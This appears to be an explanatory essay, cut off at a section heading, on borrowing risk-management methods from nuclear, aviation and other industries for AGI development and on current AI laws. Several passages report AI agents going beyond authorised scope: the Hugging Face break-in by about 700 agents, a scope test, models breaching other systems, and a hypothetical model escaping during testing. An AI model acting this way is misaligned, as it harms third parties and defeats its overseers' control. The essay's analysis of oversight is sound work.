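# Risk management for AGI development: methods from hazardous industries, long-term orientation and deep uncertainty

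## What risk management is and what AGI developers have to manage

Risk management means working out what could cause harm, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what to do about it beforehand. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, chemical plants and drug companies have developed their own versions over decades, often in response to accidents. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some of their staff and many outside researchers think AGI could cause a catastrophe. Whether the older industries' methods would work on AGI depends on the assumptions behind each method. Some of the possible harms are decades away, or so uncertain that nobody can give a probability that others trust, which raises questions the older industries seldom had to answer.

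### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if nobody goes near it, but the risk depends on how many people work beside it, how often the valves leak and whether people could escape in time. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, and according to the guide, every product has some. The guide therefore counts a product as safe if its residual risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it given its current values.

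Guide 51 does not specify how to combine probability with severity. The usual shortcut is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of killing one person then equals a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing ten thousand, since both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Few people would treat those two risks alike, and the fears about AGI mostly resemble the second.

The other standard definition is much broader. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018, since marked for revision), is a guideline for organisations of any kind and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own, so a late product launch counts, but harm to strangers counts only to the extent that the organisation has made avoiding it an objective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)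 takes the order of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51 deals with protecting human life. That seems the right choice for AGI, where most of the people at risk are neither the developer's staff nor its shareholders. From here on, "risk" has the Guide 51 meaning.

### The cycle, in a warehouse

Risk management usually has six steps, though their names differ between standards: set the scope and criteria, identify hazards, analyse the risk, evaluate it, reduce it, and review. *Example risk assessment for a warehouse*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows these steps on a small scale. The warehouse has 12 staff, and one of its hazards is the lift trucks that move the pallets.

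The scope of a risk assessment is the site, activities and people it covers, and the criteria define how much risk is too much. British law partly sets these for the manager. According to *Risk assessment*, HSE's guidance on workplace vehicles, the assessment must be "suitable and sufficient" and should help the employer decide which precautions are "reasonably practicable".

The manager identified the hazards by walking round the building, talking to the union safety representative and the supervisors, and reading the accident book. A lift truck can hurt people by hitting them, toppling, dropping its load or crushing someone with its mast.

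Analysis means estimating how likely each of these is and how bad it would be. HSE's scale for vehicles rates the chance as high or low and the injury as serious or not. The next step, evaluation, means comparing the estimate with the criteria. This warehouse already had trained drivers, roll cages, six-monthly examinations and a system for keeping vehicles and pedestrians apart, but the manager still decided on four more measures.

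Guide 51 ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designs that remove or shrink the hazard come first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users, since guards can fail and people ignore instructions. The warehouse got a separate pedestrian entrance with a barrier rail, daily truck checks, monthly floor inspections, and a warning that anyone who broke the rule on competent drivers would be disciplined. The trucks are still there, and the possibility that someone steps round the barrier is part of the residual risk.

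The manager reviews the assessment whenever equipment, tasks or workers change significantly. HSE advises employers to assess a significant change before they make it.

### What AGI is and who is trying to build it

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The term has never had a settled definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure across ten equally weighted abilities using the kinds of test psychologists give to people. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

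Some critics reject the concept of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general either, which would make it a poor yardstick. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term a vague signifier that helps executives raise money and avoid accountability. They are right that it is vague, but this matters less for risk management than it might seem, because the hazard depends on what a system can do and what it has access to, whatever it is called. The working definition, matching or exceeding people at most cognitive work, is good enough for that purpose.

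Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include Meta and the four companies compared in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta has a stated aim of "superintelligence", which its 2026 annual report defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*.

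Their systems were already very capable by late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen's (2026) article of that title. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and describes it operating a computer much as a person would to fill in forms, update customer records and test software. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. On a test that asks analysts' questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, by OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the rest wrong at least once, which is a lot for work that a client will rely on. Researchers disagree about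 whether any of this is AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel says that GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which the system helps someone who wants to do damage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) mentions cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

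Loss of control occurs when an AI system does things that its developer and users never authorised, and it can happen without anyone acting maliciously. After its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes outside its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed itself with one past incident in mind, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

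Society as a whole can be harmed without an attacker or a malfunction, for example through unemployment or biased outputs that deepen inequality. Guide 51's definition of harm fits these cases badly because it covers only damage to people's health, property and the environment, and losing a job is none of these. Ziosi and colleagues describe the guide as covering harm to society too, which goes beyond its wording. The broader reading is worth adopting for AGI, although probability and severity are harder to estimate when people disagree about what the harm is.

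### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The early ones were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to Campos and colleagues, thirteen more developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own by February 2025. Some laws now require such a document.

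Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds. The developer names something a model might be able to do, tests for it, and promises particular safeguards if the model can do it. OpenAI, for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), with levels called High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the tests and safeguards for that release, has a chapter for each category. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company launched the model on the day it published the card. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released, depending on the quality of its safeguards.

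The frameworks look less thorough than the warehouse assessment. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues found that the frameworks generally lacked a defined limit on risk, a systematic search for hazards, and even a semi-quantitative estimate of how large the risks were. Developers have since revised them, but a capability threshold covers only the hazard, which is what a model can do. The risk also depends on who would try to exploit that capability and what would stop them. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that developers may underestimate the risk if they ignore attackers' incentives, or overestimate it if they ignore ordinary practical obstacles.

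### Six conditions for borrowing a method

The warehouse manager could manage with a walk and a few conversations because of some plain facts about warehouses. The accident book existed. The trucks would be much the same next month. No truck was looking for a gap in the barrier. The methods of larger industries depend on facts of the same sort, and six of them matter most:

1. Engineers can list the failure modes (the ways the system can go wrong) in advance.
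2. Data on past failures exist.
3. The design stays stable long enough for an assessment to remain true.
4. Safeguards fail independently of one another.
5. Nothing in the system works against the safeguard.
6. The worst harm has a limit.

Nuclear and aviation engineers list failure modes with event trees, which follow a fault forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems. According to *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, carmakers grade each electronic subsystem by how bad an accident could be, how likely a failure is to lead to one, and how easily the driver could avoid it. This is harder for a language model, which has few separable parts to grade.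 The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, but it still looks right on this point.

Failure data give a numerical risk limit its meaning. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Nobody could observe an aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate the failure rate from the service records of components. No comparable record exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

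AI technology also lacks stability. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear technology changes slowly, while new AI models can make earlier risk calculations obsolete every few months. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Independence matters because it determines how much protection a second safeguard adds. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in ten thousand times. But if the same flaw causes both to fail, they fail together once in a hundred times, so the second adds no protection.

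AI developers may face opposition from people trying to misuse the model and possibly from the model itself, whereas industrial equipment does not try to get round its own safety controls. Developers also can't yet put a limit on the worst harm, because some experts consider human extinction a possible outcome and no one has shown how to rule it out. *Basic safety requirements* recommends applying to AI the rule biologists follow when they don't yet know how lethal or transmissible a virus is, which is to handle it in the most secure class of laboratory until they do.

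The table grades five industries, roughly, on the same conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: trials miss rare side effects | Partly: new products bring new ones | Partly: undiscovered flaws remain |
| Failure data | Ample for parts, scarce for meltdowns | Ample | Ample, from trials and later reports | Ample for ordinary losses, scarce for crises | Ample, but soon out of date |
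| Stable design | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent safeguards | Largely, though one flood can reach several | Largely | Partly: regulators and doctors rely on the same trials | Poorly in a crisis | Partly: one stolen password can open several doors |
| No opposition | Mostly, sabotage aside | Mostly, hijacking aside | Mostly, though microbes evolve resistance | No: traders can profit by evading limits | No |
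| Limited worst harm | Partly: a whole region, for decades | Yes | Mostly: the people who take the drug | For one firm, yes; for the whole system, hardly | Partly: whatever depends on the network |

Nuclear power and aviation, where engineers calculate accident frequencies, meet most of the conditions. Finance and cybersecurity meet few of them but resemble AI development more closely. AI Frontiers therefore proposes borrowing methods from finance to handle speed and from cybersecurity to handle adversaries. But a borrowed method still depends on all its original assumptions. Cybersecurity learned much of what it knows by studying breaches and fixing the flaws behind them, which assumes that a breach is survivable, as it usually is. AI developers cannot learn this way from a harm that nobody recovers from.

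## How risk-based regulation matches duties to risk

To prevent a catastrophe, governments have to impose duties before anything has gone wrong, but no regulator has the staff to watch every company closely. Governments usually handle this with risk-based regulation, which matches duties and oversight to the estimated risk of whatever the law covers. Risky activities face strict rules and frequent inspections, while harmless ones face few or none.

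*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how risk-based regulators work. They decide what they want to protect and how much risk they will tolerate, estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, score firms or activities, and send inspectors where the scores are highest. Britain's Financial Services Authority used fifteen categories. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) gives the simpler example of European meat inspection, where inspectors examine a carcass further if it shows signs of a danger to public health.

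Fry also finds no agreement on which practices the label covers. Black and Baldwin mostly discuss where regulators direct their enforcement, whereas the AI laws mostly vary the duties themselves. A law can aim to reduce a risk without being risk-based. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes "risk regulation", in which risk is the reason for the law or its object, from a risk-based approach, in which heavier duties apply to larger risks.

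### The alternatives

Uniform rules put the same duty on everyone. A speed limit, for example, applies to the best and worst drivers alike, which makes it easy to enforce but wasteful when most of the people it applies to are harmless.

Rights-based regulation also ignores the level of risk, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) explains, but for a different reason. If people have a right not to suffer discrimination when they apply for a job, a hiring program that discriminates only rarely still violates that right.

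A precautionary ban forbids an activity while the evidence about its dangers is still uncertain. Liability allows the activity but makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, which requires that someone survives to sue and that the defendant can afford the damages. Legislators often combine these methods. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes a European package that combines safety duties to prevent harm with liability rules for harm that still occurs.

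Britain legally required its regulators to use risk-based regulation after an official review in 2005 recommended it for all regulatory agencies. Black and Baldwin report that after the banking crisis of 2007–9, many people thought the method had failed to protect the public. This failure is relevant here because finance resembles AI development more closely than meat inspection does.

### Use, model, compute or company

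Every risk-based law needs a trigger, the fact that makes the law apply to someone. For AI, legislators have tried basing the trigger on the use of a system, the model itself, the amount of computation used to train it, and the company that built it.

Basing duties on how a system is used suits a program that does one thing, such as scoring loan applications, but it suits a general-purpose model badly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which tried to cover every AI system with a material influence on decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill would still have missed some of the worst dangers, such as a model that learns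 during training to deceive people, because the model's users can hardly detect the deception and may be its victims.

A rule could instead apply to models with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. But researchers disagree about how to measure such properties and which of them matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a developer would then have a reason not to look for these properties, since finding one would make the developer subject to the rule. And legislators would have to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

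Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, stands in for these properties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but relatively easy to measure. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) judged that the EU threshold probably covered several existing models and the US threshold probably covered none.

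Training compute became a worse proxy for risk soon afterwards. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he asked whether systems should be regulated by their actual risks instead of their cost and computation. At about the same time OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it computes before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict the results of a training run from the resources that went into it, so they get less advance warning when capability comes from elsewhere.

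Counting the operations is also difficult. Lawmakers must decide whether to include failed training runs and the computation used to produce artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules leave out discarded branches of development, companies could hide much of their work. These problems matter less if the threshold serves only as a first filter, as in the scheme that *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes. There, a developer above the threshold must carry out an extensive risk assessment, which determines its further duties.

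### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the company because, they argue, some of the dangers have nothing to do with any model's properties. A foreign state might steal an algorithmic secret, a saboteur might get a job at the company, or management might quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent reckless decisions. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI.

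They compare banks with drug makers. A drug maker can do little to make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's product can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing and running its models after release and may use one model to build or guard others. Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. The developer could report regularly on any dangerous behaviour it has found in any model it is training, storing or deploying.

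A company might split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat linked firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice.

They take more seriously the objection that a company rule covers too little. If cheap models eventually help people make biological weapons, the danger will come from firms and individuals far below any spending threshold. They admit that they have no very good answer, but maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules. Their own evidence strengthens the objection. They argue against compute thresholds by pointing out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months, but falling costs also undermine a spending threshold, though more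 slowly.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, objects that the debate treats AI as a single thing when it is a layered system, and asks where each risk attaches. For a home-made pathogen, that point might be the laboratory supplier. A company trigger is still the best of the four for the dangers of AGI development itself, but it does not cover everything that happens downstream.

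### The laws and proposals

The measures now on the table mix these triggers.

| Measure | What brings someone under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, risk tiers | The use of the system | Bans in force; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 training operations | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
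| California, SB 53 | 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developing frontier models | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Voluntary |
| Australian plan | Being a "frontier AI" company, so far undefined | Announced in November |
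| Anthropic's federal bill | Training very large models, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Private draft |

The EU AI Act sorts uses into tiers and bans a few outright, such as social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Tiers based on use are an awkward fit for general tools. For example, William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says the ban also covers an image generator with many legitimate uses if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards do not reliably prevent them.

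High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and safety components in medical devices. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks systematically and pass a conformity assessment before sale. Other systems are subject to no duties or only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

A general-purpose model belongs to no single tier, so the Act has a separate regime for it. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act classifies the model as posing "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency,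 copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It might open formal proceedings in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg (Newsit, *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

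California's SB 53 bases a developer's duties on training compute and company revenue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual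 revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois is the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A compliance audit can establish whether a developer met its obligations, but not whether those obligations were enough.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 used California's revenue figure and a similar definition of catastrophe, and would have required audits every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which had not reached the House floor by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws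 of all three states. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

At federal level, the United States has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). These measures are sensible, but a signatory can drop them when they become inconvenient. Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, and Anthropic decided not to submit Claude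 Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to a September overview on the legal site Mondaq.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for companies:

- keep models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
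- report incidents rapidly
- publish a safety framework
- keep up with revised standards

A new regulator would enforce them. The announcement included no draft law, start date or threshold, so nobody can yet say which companies it would cover. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website.

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill follows the company's earlier framework, which covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators, who would tell the Department of Commerce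 about any imminent serious risk within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale California defines as catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had already warned in September, according to Mondaq, that AI companies lobbying for regulation might be trying to protect themselves from smaller rivals. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework count against that suspicion. The company's self-interest is easier to see in the parts of the bill that override some state laws and give the government few grounds for stopping a model.

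### Does AGI development suit this kind of regulation?

The argument that risk-based regulation matches duties to risk assumes that regulators can rank the risks beforehand, that what they rank is what causes the harm, that they can measure it, and that they can revise the categories fast enough.

Fry doubts the ranking, arguing from Julia Black's work that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Even with perfect numbers, regulators could still rank the risks differently. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019), imagines a regulator that can tackle only one of several problems. Problem A has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, an expected loss of $10. Problem C has a 50% chance of causing $60, an expected loss of $30. Problem D has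 a 70% chance of causing $40, an expected loss of $28, but it costs only $10 to prevent, against $25 for C. Using the same risk analysis, the regulator would pick A if it targeted the biggest hazard, C if it targeted the biggest risk, and D if it wanted the most benefit for its money.

Supporters of risk-based regulation reply that a law can work with a much cruder ranking. A model that can find unknown flaws in software clearly deserves more scrutiny than a spam filter, even without a probability of harm for either. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the chief task of early regulation is to find out how large the risks are, so the law can't wait for the answer. This is a convincing reason to inspect the frontier developers first, but it doesn't settle how much safety the inspector should demand, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

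Regulating each model separately is a problem because harm often comes from combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable autonomous model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has some. Either alone might pass a test that the two together would fail. Many copies of one small model could also do things that a single copy could not. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, as AFP (2026) reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. A regulator that ranks companies instead of models can ask about all the combinations inside one company, but this does little to address combinations that a customer assembles from two developers' models, which the regulator can't see.

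The European evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They cannot test every frontier model thoroughly, and much of what they know will come from the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. The regulator can read revenue and research spending from company accounts. Outside auditors and evaluators can do the slower work of examining the models, provided that they get enough access and do not depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract. So the regulator can find out fairly easily which companies the law covers, but still not how dangerous their models are.

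The assumption that rules will be revised as risks change looks like the weakest premise of risk-based regulation. Black and Baldwin write that regulators that can't adapt apply yesterday's controls to today's problems. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. The best answer is to put only what changes slowly in the statute, above all which companies it covers, and leave tests and safeguards to documents that can be revised quickly. California requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and Australia wants companies to respond to updated standards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has begun taking stock of new capabilities, incidents and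 the automation of AI research. But if developers can revise their frameworks quickly, they can also weaken them quickly, unless someone outside the company has to approve the change.

### A model that is dangerous before release

Suppose a developer trains a powerful model, uses it in-house to speed up its research and does not plan to release it for months. During a test, the model reaches the internet, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt.

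The EU AI Act's use-based tiers are little help because the developer has neither sold the system nor put it to a listed use. The Act's compute threshold looks more promising, but it has exemptions for research. Newsit reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the summer's break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though this interpretation is untested. The scope of the duty to report "serious incidents" is also uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

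California's law covers the developer because it applies to anyone who has started to train a model above the threshold. Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the break-in may not have to be reported. According to the National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and a model's deception counts if the model used it against its developer to get around safety controls. A model that got out through a gap in security and injured nobody might meet neither condition.

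Illinois would require an audit once a year from 2028. Anthropic's bill would let a judge halt a model's use as well as its release, but only if more than 50 people or $1 billion were at stake. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's periodic report would cover the case best because it includes models that a developer is still training or only storing. Its value would depend heavily on how often reports were due. If reports were due every three months and a developer produced a new model every eleven weeks, the developer could train a dangerous system, rely on it and replace it before the next report.

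## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

No safeguard removes all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Inspectors need that decision to know how much safety to demand of a frontier AI developer. Older industries often set a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do before extra safeguards are required.

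### Where the older limits come from

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each "failure condition" that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Regulators based the number on the accident record. According to European guidance on the rule, airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

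French railways apply the same idea more directly. Under a rule called GAMAB, from a phrase meaning "at least as good overall", a new transport system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. This avoids an argument about how much risk is acceptable in the abstract, but it works only if the old system has a safety record. A new AI model has a predecessor, but a few months of using that predecessor without an accident provide almost no evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

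Britain sorts risks into three bands, set out in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk in the top band is intolerable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom band is "broadly acceptable", about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. A risk in between is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same bands for nuclear sites, and *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives some of ONR's own figures.

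| Risk | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a person off a nuclear site, from accidents there (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |
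| Accidents at a nuclear site killing 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Papers on AI sometimes give the wrong unit for these figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, quotes the British nuclear limits for a member of the public as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year". In ONR's own table, the limits apply to a person and cover accidents anywhere on the site. A limit on each plant would let a family living beside six reactors face six times the risk. American regulators do use the reactor-year, but for damage to the reactor core, which may kill nobody. The chance of such damage must stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan.

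HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the debate is therefore about risks in the middle band.

### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") means that an operator must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The test goes back to a 1949 court case against Britain's National Coal Board. The courts have never settled how much is "gross", so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides case by case. For high risks, it starts from a factor of ten, a figure it takes from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Suppose a filter would prevent harm worth £1 million. With a factor of ten,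 the operator must fit it unless it costs more than £10 million.

The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three bands, and no law requires a risk to be tolerable. ONR uses the bands to decide where to focus. It may let a site keep operating above the upper limit if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk soon, because closing a store of old nuclear waste, for example, would leave the waste in place.

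In practice operators usually start with what ONR calls relevant good practice, the standards it already recognises as satisfying the law, rather than with a calculation. They then ask whether they could reasonably do more. AI developers have few settled standards, and the practices they do have come largely from companies racing one another. A safeguard that delays a release by two months could also look grossly expensive if the developer counts the lost revenue. There is a similar argument in the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British regulation for the government, complained that regulators often give too little weight to the cost of delay when they judge what is proportionate.

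The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* extends the bands to a young industry, rocket launches. But established industries struggle with them. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes companies applying HSE's criteria in very different ways.

Deliberate attacks are a bigger obstacle for AI. ONR does not use its risk framework for security decisions, because numerical estimates poorly capture how an intelligent adversary plans ahead. It instead considers current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what an attack could do. By this distinction, all misuse of AI is a security problem, and so would be a model that worked against its developer's safeguards. AI developers therefore have little reason to trust similar numerical estimates of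 the risk from hackers.

### Accidents that kill many at once

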